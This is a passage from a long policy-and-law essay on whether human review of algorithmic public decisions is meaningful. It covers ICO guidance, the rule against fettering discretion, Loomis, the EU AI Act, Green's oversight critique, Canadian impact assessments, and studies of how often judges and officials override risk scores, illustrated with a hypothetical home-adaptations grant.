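| Has discretion and authority to alter it | Yes in law, though a grant for him means refusing someone in the first 80 |
| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Unlikely, if nobody told her what the score measures |
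| Takes account of the relevant data and factors | No, she didn't open the attachments |

The ICO wants the reviewer to apply these criteria every time. Spot checks aren't enough, because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, since it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. On this point the view differs most from the one that asks only for accountability and good results. The manager who accepted a threshold of 70 may be the right person to blame, but on the ICO's reading her involvement doesn't make any individual refusal a human decision.

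For simple rules, such as which payment cards a shop takes, the ICO accepts that a person decides by setting the rule and the software merely applies it. It rejects that argument where the system evaluates personal information, as a score for need does, so the city could not rely on the fact that a person set the threshold.

If the criteria are taken literally and a proper review takes 20 minutes, 1,000 files would need more than 44 working days, and the officer has two. The law gives the city an alternative to spending that time or pretending that the officer's review is meaningful. Once it has a legal basis for using health data, it can admit that the tool decides and offer the Article 22C safeguards. If 50 of the 900 refused households then asked for a human review, 20 minutes each would take a little over two days. The weakness is that the households who complain may not be the ones the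 tool got wrong, and a household that has never heard of the threshold is unlikely to complain about it.

None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, and in a November report on online advertising the ICO (2026) still described its code of practice on the subject as forthcoming. Article 22D also allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to declare that a certain kind of involvement, such as a rushed review, is or isn't meaningful.

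Practice seems to fall short of the draft. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Councils aren't part of this evidence, but they have the same reason to describe their tools this way.

### Discretion that officials must actually use

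Common-law courts reached a similar position long before data protection law existed. If Parliament gives an official a choice, she mustn't "fetter" her discretion by binding herself to a rule in advance, or hand the choice to someone Parliament didn't choose.

In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords applied the rule against fettering to a cut-off much like the city's. A ministry that paid investment grants refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent some £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each and received no grant. The judges upheld the policy, saying that a department that receives a great many applications may adopt a precise rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

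That would let the city keep its threshold of 70, but it would have to consider exceptions for a household at 69 with unusual circumstances. The standard refusal letter rules out exceptions unless somebody at the city reads the replies.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) apply these rules to software in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*. They argue that uncritical reliance on an algorithm is probably unlawful in Britain, because an official who defers to an in-house tool fetters her discretion, and one who defers to a supplier's tool improperly delegates it. They are right to say "probably", since they found that automation bias had not become a major due process concern in any of the six other countries they examined, though some Australian reports had briefly raised it.

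Their own checklist is hard to reconcile with the law. When software is far better than people at part of a task, they recommend effectively barring staff from interfering with its output, because interference makes the results worse. An officer who can't interfere has no discretion over that part. Legislators can get the better results and still preserve discretion by openly giving the calculation to the tool and keeping the officer's discretion for hardship and other matters of judgement.

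Australia has written the rule against fettering into statute. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a court can set aside a discretionary decision that follows a rule or policy "without regard to the merits of the particular case". It can also set aside a decision taken at the behest of another person. Mr Hale could rely on the first ground more easily, since a tool isn't a person, though its supplier is a legal person.

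An Australian tax case shows that insisting on human thought can also hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and the computer produced a letter that appeared to let a man settle his debt, interest included, for a lump sum. The tax office later called this a mistake and pursued him for more interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had never decided to settle, because no officer had gone through the mental process of reaching a decision. Under the same reasoning, a city could disown a grant letter it regretted by showing that nobody had thought about it. A defender of meaningful involvement therefore needs to add that only the affected person, not the public body, may rely on its absence.

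### What an authority must find out first

The new British safeguards don't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it. In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Samiul Huq (2026), a different author from the one who wrote on the right to a human decision, argues that an old duty to make inquiries can fill part of this gap.

The duty comes from a dispute about grammar schools. Tameside's council had agreed to replace them with comprehensive schools. After a local election, a new majority decided to keep them, which meant selecting pupils in a hurry while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State considered this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the old plan. In 1976 the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable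 steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State had not found out whether the council could select pupils tolerably well without the teachers.

Samiul Huq says that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry covers the suitability and reliability of the system as well as the facts of the case. How far the inquiry extends depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool. For the home adaptations fund, somebody would have to ask what the score of 72 measures and how well. If it measures ambulance calls for falls, a city that wants to help people leave their homes has asked the wrong question, as the minister did.

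Because the duty falls on the authority, it covers people whom a test of the signing official misses. The manager who bought the tool can breach it, and it applies to the 900 files as much as to the 100. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the duty can also be used against public bodies that fail to collect systemic information, such as a city that never finds out what happened to the households it refused. The law firm Browne Jacobson already warns councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from.

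But judges apply the duty lightly. In a case about reburying King Richard III, the High Court said that an authority decides for itself how far to inquire, and that a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strong enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a tool, the more the tool's reliability matters to a rational decision. He may be right about the principle, but a lenient judge could accept a supplier's brochure that gives an accuracy figure, and Mr Hale would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether it was enough.

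### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

American judges faced the question in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS rated his risk as high. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a calculation that the tool's maker kept secret.

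The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set conditions for the future. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the scores. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the scores are based on data about groups and that some studies have questioned whether they treat minority offenders fairly. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place.

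*Loomis* is much easier for a public body to satisfy than *SCHUFA*. It forbids letting a score settle the matter, while the European judges objected to heavy reliance on a score even when a bank made the formal choice. The Wisconsin judges were also reassured that the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. He may well have been right, but nobody could check, and a judge who has seen a number isn't well placed to know what he would have done without it. Samaha's warning about machines that write reasons also applies to the requirement of independent reasons, which the draft letter on the officer's screen would meet.

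### Europe's AI Act, and its later start

The EU's AI Act covers the conditions in which reviewers work, whether or not decisions are solely automated. Under Article 14, suppliers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk list in Annex III includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would probably cover a tool like the city's.

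Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, points out that this right applies even when a human is involved in the decision. It therefore covers people whose files an official reviewed, whom *Dun & Bradstreet* may not cover.

Most of this does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems, including Article 14, now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

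Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation that it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A resident who asks for an explanation today may therefore be told that no system is legally high-risk yet.

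### Tools that only prepare the file

Even after 2027, Article 6(3) will exempt some tools on the Annex III list from being classed as high-risk. A tool can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields notes that suppliers themselves declare that their systems aren't high-risk.

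The word "preparatory" is the problem, because sorting, searching and summarising all prepare a decision, and in the invented city they largely made it. The Act's preamble gives file indexing, searching and text processing as examples of preparatory work. If a search function never brings up the doctor's letter, Mr Hale could lose his ramp without anyone calling the search a decision.

Defenders of the exemption can reasonably reply that every office prepares files, and that if all preparation were high-risk, a council would need an oversight plan for its search box. They can add that a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or finances, so the city's scoring tool wouldn't qualify for the exemption.

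For the rest, the European Commission interprets the article strictly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. According to the draft, as quoted by the AI governance company Enzai, the conditions "must be interpreted narrowly" and an exempt system should not "materially influence" the outcome. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger one whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The city therefore couldn't exempt a search tool, a summariser and a ranker by calling each one preparatory if their joint outputs had that influence.

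These replies answer most of the objection, but they can't change the fact that a summary's influence depends on its reader. A five-line summary has little effect on an officer who opens every attachment, but it decides the case when the officer has only nine minutes. The supplier has to classify the tool before it knows which kind of officer will use it. The exemption would therefore be safer if the public body that sets the workload also had to confirm that the tool was merely preparatory, and to check again when the workload changed.

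### "A human reviews the output"

In the United States, federal agencies decide which of their own AI tools are "high-impact". Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires safeguards for these tools, including an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety.

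*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security has applied this to immigration enforcement. The memorandum presumes some uses to be high-impact. In its inventory, the department said that several of its tools in this group were not, because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions. One is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border. The department explained that the AI "merely alerts" agents to things it was trained to detect. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

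The department has a reasonable case on the tower. An agent who follows an alert can see whether a person is there, so the alert is hard information in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and the agent bases the decision to arrest on what they find. Part of Froude's argument is also too broad. She says that an AI output necessarily affects what people do next because they can't unsee it. The same is true of a colleague's phone call, and something that influences a decision isn't automatically its principal basis.

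Her objection is much stronger against the department's general reasoning. The memorandum's phrase "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an output can be a main ground for a decision that a person also considered. "We did not fully rely on it" is far easier to establish than that the output was not a principal basis. By the department's standard, Mr Hale's refusal would not be high-impact either, since the officer read the summary and thought about it before she clicked.

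A defender of the memorandum could say that its definition is sound and the department misread it. That seems right, so a better definition wouldn't help much. An agency that classifies its own tools, and avoids paperwork by deciding that they matter little, will tend to find that a human was in charge. The same holds for suppliers that make their own declarations under Article 6(3) and for the employers who described their recruitment tools as decision support.

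## The view that the public must authorise the tool first

Some critics conclude that a council, a legislature or the public itself must approve a tool before officials act on its advice, because reviewing a single file doesn't reopen the choices made in designing the tool. Before the first application arrived, somebody had chosen what the score should predict, which data it should use and where to set the threshold. Even if Mr Hale appeals, somebody reads his doctor's letter and he gets his ramp, the tool will score similar files the same way next spring, and the 900 households below the threshold will still have their refusals.

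### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They include laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals of American risk-scoring tools, and they take three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human step avoids the rule, and a right to human review afterwards burdens the person already harmed |
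| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | Officials tend to overrule the software in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines it, and the usual aids, such as explanations, do little to help |

Green's first complaint about these policies is that the safeguard doesn't work. In the studies he reviewed, people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, and training reduced automation bias without removing it. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Much of this evidence comes from experiments, and all of it predates the language models that now summarise files for officials.

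Green also objects that requiring a human reviewer reassures people about tools an agency should never have bought and shifts the blame to the reviewer. This objection would stand even if officials were excellent at catching errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would hold the chief and the suppliers responsible, since they chose the system.

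He also finds a contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling on risk scores in sentencing. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that changes none. This criticism is a little unfair, since a score could change the sentence in a few close cases without deciding most. But the Wisconsin judges upheld Loomis's sentence partly because they believed the score had made no difference to it.

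### Justify the tool, then ask permission

Green wants an agency to publish a written justification before it adopts a tool for high-stakes decisions. The justification would start with "red lines", uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable. He counts police facial recognition among them.

For other uses, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is good, software can do most of the work, and too much human interference could make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the tool improves their decisions.

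The agency would also have to test the people and the tool together. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with lay people and then with the officials who would use the tool, and continuing to monitor after adoption. None of the policies he surveyed required such tests before deployment.

The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. His model for local government is a 2018 surveillance technology ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a city department must publish a report on the technology's proposed uses, impacts and governance, and the city council discusses the report at an open meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies he suggests the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them in the final version.

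Mr Hale's city would have failed at the first stage of Green's scheme. Nobody had tested whether the officer decides better with the summary than without it, and it takes discretion to compare a man who can't leave his house with a family whose bath is dangerous. But the officer would then decide alone, with 54 seconds per file. Green points out that an agency that rejects a tool doesn't have to carry on as before. In this case, though, the alternative is more staff, and a council that votes down the tool has to find the money for them.

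### When programmers make the rules

Danielle Citron had already given a legal reason for asking the public first in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, which applied more than 900 rules that the state had never put out for public comment. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), the system ended public health insurance for breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that no law authorised, and refused food stamps to people with drug convictions, in violation of Colorado law. Such errors came more often from inattention than from malice, but the programmers had in effect made law without the public notice that lawmaking requires.

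Citron also argued that vetting software costs a lot once and then benefits every applicant. By contrast, when American courts decide how much procedure a person is due, they assume that an extra check is cheap in one case but expensive across thousands.

In the 2021 article, Calo and Citron went further and asked why agencies that automate should have power at all. The US Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, and the usual defence of agencies that make and apply rules is that a complicated world needs their expertise and flexibility. They argue that an agency loses this defence if it hands decisions to software its own staff can't explain, since Congress could just as well hire the software company itself.

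Their strongest example is Arkansas, which in 2016 replaced nurses' home visits with an algorithm that assessed how much care disabled people needed. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they didn't know how it worked. The agency and its partners had missed errors that the people suing them found, and conceded that they often lacked the expertise to detect such errors. A court ordered the state to stop using the algorithm. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed its automated system's fraud findings and had reversed 64% of them by August 2017.

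These cases come from lawsuits, so they may be the worst ones, although Calo and Citron suspect that many more never reach a court. They also accept that officials could, in theory, become experts in their own systems. If so, the fault is officials' ignorance of those systems, and an agency whose staff could explain and change its software would keep its claim to power. Two decades of failures have left them sceptical, but they don't want to ban automation. They blame underfunding for much of it, and they want agencies to adopt only tools that add to their expertise and responsiveness.

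### Decisions that no vote should hand over

Asking for approval assumes that some tools deserve it. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan doubt that this holds for software that uses machine learning to predict what will happen to an individual and bases a decision on the prediction. They argue that such tools fail by the standards their developers claim to meet, including accuracy and fairness, and that developers should have to show that their tools do meet them.

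Two of their reasons apply to the home adaptations fund. The event a tool can predict is often a poor substitute for what people care about, just as ambulance calls are a poor measure of need. Even a correct prediction may not be enough to decide what to do, since knowing that a woman will probably fall doesn't show that a ramp would prevent it. Their case is weaker where the law names the event to predict, as New York's bail law did with missed court dates.

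Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop Engin and Hand's (2025) idea of a "non-delegable core", a class of decisions that need a human author however good the AI's output is. A decision belongs to this core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. Somebody must be responsible for such a decision, in the sense that others can punish, remove or overrule them. That person must take part in making the decision, not just review the output afterwards.

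Engin and colleagues expect better technology to increase the danger, because the better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients while the government progressively removed human review. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is an odd example, since the system performed badly. It shows that institutions defer to software they believe in, which is worrying, but it is little evidence about software that deserves their trust.

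They answer three objections:

- People wrote the rules that the software follows. Engin and colleagues reply that this doesn't help in a case that the rules failed to foresee.
- A second AI system could check the first. They say that this lengthens the chain of authority without putting a person at the end of it.
- Software can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. They agree, but hold that this improves the outputs and leaves open who answers for them.

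The argument depends on the last reply, which Schmitz and Bryson's account of responsibility can be used to challenge. If the council can dismiss the manager who adopted the tool, somebody answers for its refusals. Engin and colleagues therefore need the further claim that answering for a tool is different from answering for a particular decision. That claim is persuasive when a court takes a child from its parents, who can reasonably expect somebody to have judged their family. It is less persuasive for a decision about a ramp, because Mr Hale can apply again next year. Engin and colleagues' criterion of moral judgement is also broad enough to cover most of what a welfare office does, and they leave others to work out the boundary in each field.

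The non-delegable core also limits what the public can authorise. If a council voted unanimously to let software decide which children to remove from their families, Engin and colleagues would still object, and some of Green's red lines would still apply. Anyone who wants both public approval and fixed limits has to say who sets the limits. A legislature or a constitutional court could set them, but an agency that wants to buy a tool could not.

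### The person being judged

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, thinks that research on human oversight focuses on the wrong person. It mostly examines whether a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement when using a tool. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person being judged can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

That is more than a right to an explanation. European law might entitle Mr Hale to an explanation, but that explanation would take for granted that the score measures the right thing. Ji wants people to be able to question the goal too, so Mr Hale could argue that the fund should help people leave their homes, whatever the ambulance records show. Ji writes mainly about life choices such as careers and offers no data on public bodies. Still, the argument gives a reason to consult applicants directly, because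 wheelchair users are a small minority of any electorate and can easily be outvoted.

### Canada's questionnaire and register

Governments have adopted parts of this programme, mainly its documentation requirements. Since 2019, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers place a system in one of four impact levels. The level determines the required safeguards.

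*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) studies the assessment of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. The tool can find an applicant eligible but can't refuse anyone. Officers make every refusal without seeing the tool's analysis, so it can't sway them as the ticked boxes swayed the home adaptations officer. In its assessment, the immigration department put the tool at level 2, "moderate", and rated its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

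The form has 65 questions about risk, and only nine ask for a written explanation. To see what it might miss, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. About 5% of the posts concerned visitor visas. Applicants tried to work out how much money they needed in the bank and whether their nationality counted against them. They also compared waiting times, and one wanted her parents to arrive before her baby was due. The tool speeds up routine cases, so people whose cases it classes as complex benefit least.

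The posts are few, and their writers chose to post. The posts are also weak evidence about the tool, because officers wrote the refusals and applicants would have had to guess at the criteria even without software. The finding about the form is firmer, because a questionnaire of mostly yes-or-no answers has nowhere to record how a long wait affects a family.

Public registers are meant to show which tools exist. Amsterdam and Helsinki were early adopters, and Canada published its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, coded all 409 entries in the Canadian register. Government staff are the intended users of 86% of the systems. The entries describe what each tool does and how much time it should save, but rarely how staff learn to interpret its output or how much discretion they keep. One border agency tool matches names against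 28 banks of personal data, yet its entry contains almost nothing about how officers treat the matches.

Few entries in the register mention a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues also cite a separate count, which found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Chinook, which condenses visa applications into short views for officers, isn't listed under that name. The immigration department says it is a spreadsheet tool, not AI. But it does much the same job as the five-line summary that decided Mr Hale's case, so a register that includes only tools defined as AI can leave out the ones that matter most.

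Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses a high-risk system. The assessment must set out whom the system will affect, how it might harm them, how people will oversee it and how those affected can complain. The body must then notify a supervisory authority. This duty was postponed along with other high-risk rules and doesn't apply until December 2027. Unlike Cambridge's ordinance, none of these instruments gives an elected body the power to refuse a tool.

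### Could a council judge a scoring tool?

Most councillors won't know what a threshold of 70 means, but its consequences are easy to describe. Suppose lowering it to 60 would send the officer 250 files instead of 100. At nine minutes each, she would need five working days instead of two. The council could then decide whether reviewing 150 more households is worth three more days of her time. The choice between predicting ambulance calls and predicting admissions to residential care is just as easy to debate.

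An auditor would have to judge whether the score predicts either of them well. The council can order the audit, but it has to trust somebody's reading of the results. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) offers high-level questions about whether a predictive task is legitimate and suits the available data. A committee could put these questions to a supplier.

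Lay people may also notice what experts miss. The errors in Arkansas came to light because disabled residents and their lawyers looked for them. Under a theory in *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022), decision support is legitimate only if the provider's justification convinces the people it addresses and the provider actively seeks out as many and as diverse counterarguments as possible. A consultation that the city advertised only on its procurement page would not meet the second condition.

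The harder problem is who counts as the public. Foreigners who apply for Canadian visas can't vote in Canada, so a parliamentary vote on the triage tool would give them no voice. Publishing a proposal for comment would serve them better if the government accepted comments from abroad.

### A rubber stamp one level up

A council can approve a tool as thoughtlessly as an officer confirms a refusal. Councillors who depend on the department for information are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior. If the department brings only one proposal, they also face the take-it-or-leave-it offer that Romer and Rosenthal described. If they vote no, the officer goes back to spending 54 seconds on each file, and almost any tool looks better than that. This pressure may help explain why, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making*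 (2026), too many US state leaders consider how they will use AI before asking whether to use it.

A rule that the department must bring at least one real alternative, such as a costed plan to hire a second officer, would reduce its influence over the council's choice. Unlike the officer, the council decides only once, so it can spend three hours asking about the tool and correct a fault that would otherwise affect all 1,000 households. The minutes also record how each councillor voted.

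Approval can go out of date, however. Canada's National Research Council, which reviewed the visa tool, endorsed retraining its models every three months. If an elected council approved a model like that in March, officials would be using a different one by June. The elected council would do better to approve what should stay fixed, such as the predicted outcome, the kinds of data and the number of files a person will read, and to require a new vote if any of these changes.

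### Paper checklists

Officials were using statistics to predict behaviour long before they had computers. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a 1928 study by Ernest Burgess of the factors behind success and failure on parole in Illinois. If the city used a paper form that gave points for a wheelchair and for living alone, and closed every file below 70, it would be making the same kinds of choices as the tool's designers. A supporter of prior approval should accept that the form needs a vote too. Colorado's 900 rules were instructions written by people and involved no machine learning, and Citron's complaint was about who had approved them.

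The non-delegable core would also rule out some checklists, because a clerk who adds up points and cannot depart from the total hardly makes the decision. Green's procedure doesn't require a vote on every form because it covers only high-stakes uses, but someone still has to decide which uses those are.

The demand is less fair when the alternative is an officer's unaided judgement. Green places the burden of proof on the agency that wants an algorithm, but he asks for no comparable evidence about an officer who assesses applications alone, even though the public never voted on her judgement either. If the tool does better than she does, some ramps go to the wrong houses during every year of deliberation, and Engin and colleagues accept that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would help. The report that goes to the council should therefore compare the tool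 with the people it would assist, as Coglianese and Lai demand of critics. The department could have the officer and the tool each assess a sample of last year's applications, visit the households to see who needed help most, and give the council both sets of errors before it votes.

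## How often officials depart from AI advice

Even a tool that a council has approved will sometimes give wrong advice, and the usual safeguard is an official who can refuse to follow it. Whether officials do refuse, and whether they refuse in the right cases, are questions of fact. The number people usually quote in reply is the override rate. Two other quantities matter at least as much:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that officials don't follow.
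- The change in outcomes is how much better or worse the final decisions are than the ones officials would have made without the tool.

Suppose again that the city's tool gets 85 of the 100 forwarded files right and 15 wrong, but that the number of grants is not fixed. Two officers each override 10% of its recommendations. The first reverses ten that are all wrong, so her catch rate is 67% and five errors remain. The second reverses ten at random. On average, 1.5 of those were wrong and 8.5 were right, so he ends up with 22 errors, seven more than if he had accepted every recommendation. If each officer would have made 25 errors working alone, the tool has improved both sets of decisions, reducing her errors by 20 and his by three.

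Any office can count overrides. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and measuring the change in outcomes requires knowing what officials would have done without advice. Researchers have found partial ways around both problems, mostly by studying judges.

### Volunteers with a doubtful score

Psychologists documented automation bias mainly in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable machines every day. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reported three online experiments in the Netherlands that tested for it. Each participant played a school board member deciding which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, a table showed a personnel officer's short written assessment and a predicted performance score from 1 to 10.

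The researchers built in a conflict. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate. The table gives the share who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

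| Participants | Score came from an algorithm | Score came from consultants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Few people followed the score. The citizens trusted the algorithm no more than they trusted the consultants, and the civil servants trusted it less, probably because of a scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, officials had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, and the government had resigned over it a few weeks before the survey. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference in trust between the algorithm's score and the consultants' was small enough to be chance.

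The experiments are good evidence that people give a computer's number no special weight when they can see a contradicting assessment next to it. They are weaker evidence about an officer with nine minutes per file. The participants had a single decision to make and all the evidence in one small table, whereas Mr Hale's doctor's letter was one click away. The experiments also can't show whether participants were right to overrule the score. If it was 95% accurate, the large majority who ignored it may well have dismissed the wrong teacher.

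Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the name El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

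That result is weaker than it looks. It passes the usual test of statistical significance only if one assumes in advance which way the bias runs. Most of the gap also came from people who thought consultants had produced the score (12.9% against 6.2%). When the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The civil servants were instead less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. The researchers think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, though people on a survey panel linked to the government may also have wanted to look fair.

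American experiments offer more support for selective adherence. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on AI advice to judges, people who saw the score predicted better than those who didn't, but still significantly worse than the score alone. Participants also followed the score more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In a similar experiment from the same year, participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

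### Kentucky's judges drift back

Judges know the law and answer for their decisions, so they may behave differently from volunteers. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to use a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. But The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, because judges were returning to their old habits. Stevenson also found that judges were more likely to override a low score when the defendant was Black.

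The economist Albright compared Kentucky bail cases that came with a recommendation to cases that didn't. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges changed their decisions even though the predicted risk was the same. The recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright's results fit the idea that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could share the blame if a released defendant did something terrible.

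### When an override serves another goal

Virginia's sentencing program shows why it can be hard to say which overrides are mistakes. In the 1990s the state set out to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to free up beds for violent offenders who were serving longer terms. From July 2002, officials filled in a form that scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences on factors such as age, employment and criminal record. If the score fell below a cutoff, the judge's cover sheet had a tick in the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

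Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders whom a risk assessment form recommended for diversion. The advice still influenced judges. Among offenders who were nearly alike but scored just on either side of the cutoff, those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

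The researchers compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after the state introduced the form. The overall rate of imprisonment among eligible offenders did not change. Judges imprisoned more of the people with high scores and fewer of those with low scores, which should have reduced crime, but the researchers found no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the form less over the years.

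Part of the reason was age. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the form gave young people high scores, but judges continued to treat youth as a reason for mercy. If they had followed the form exactly, the chance of imprisonment for young offenders would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. It rose by 4. In the later version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strict compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

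If the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime, many of these overrides were mistakes. But judges may also consider how much blame an offender deserves, so sparing a 19-year-old could be right. Likewise, the officer could have been right to give Mr Hale his ramp because he hadn't been outside since January, even if a city that measured success by ambulance calls would count the grant as wasted.

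Other goals can't justify every override, though. In the courts where the form seemed to have the most influence, the gap between Black and white offenders' sentences widened. This was partly because Black offenders had higher scores and partly because judges were harsher with them than with white offenders who had the same score. No lawful purpose of sentencing explains that difference in treatment.

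### Judges with the same override rate

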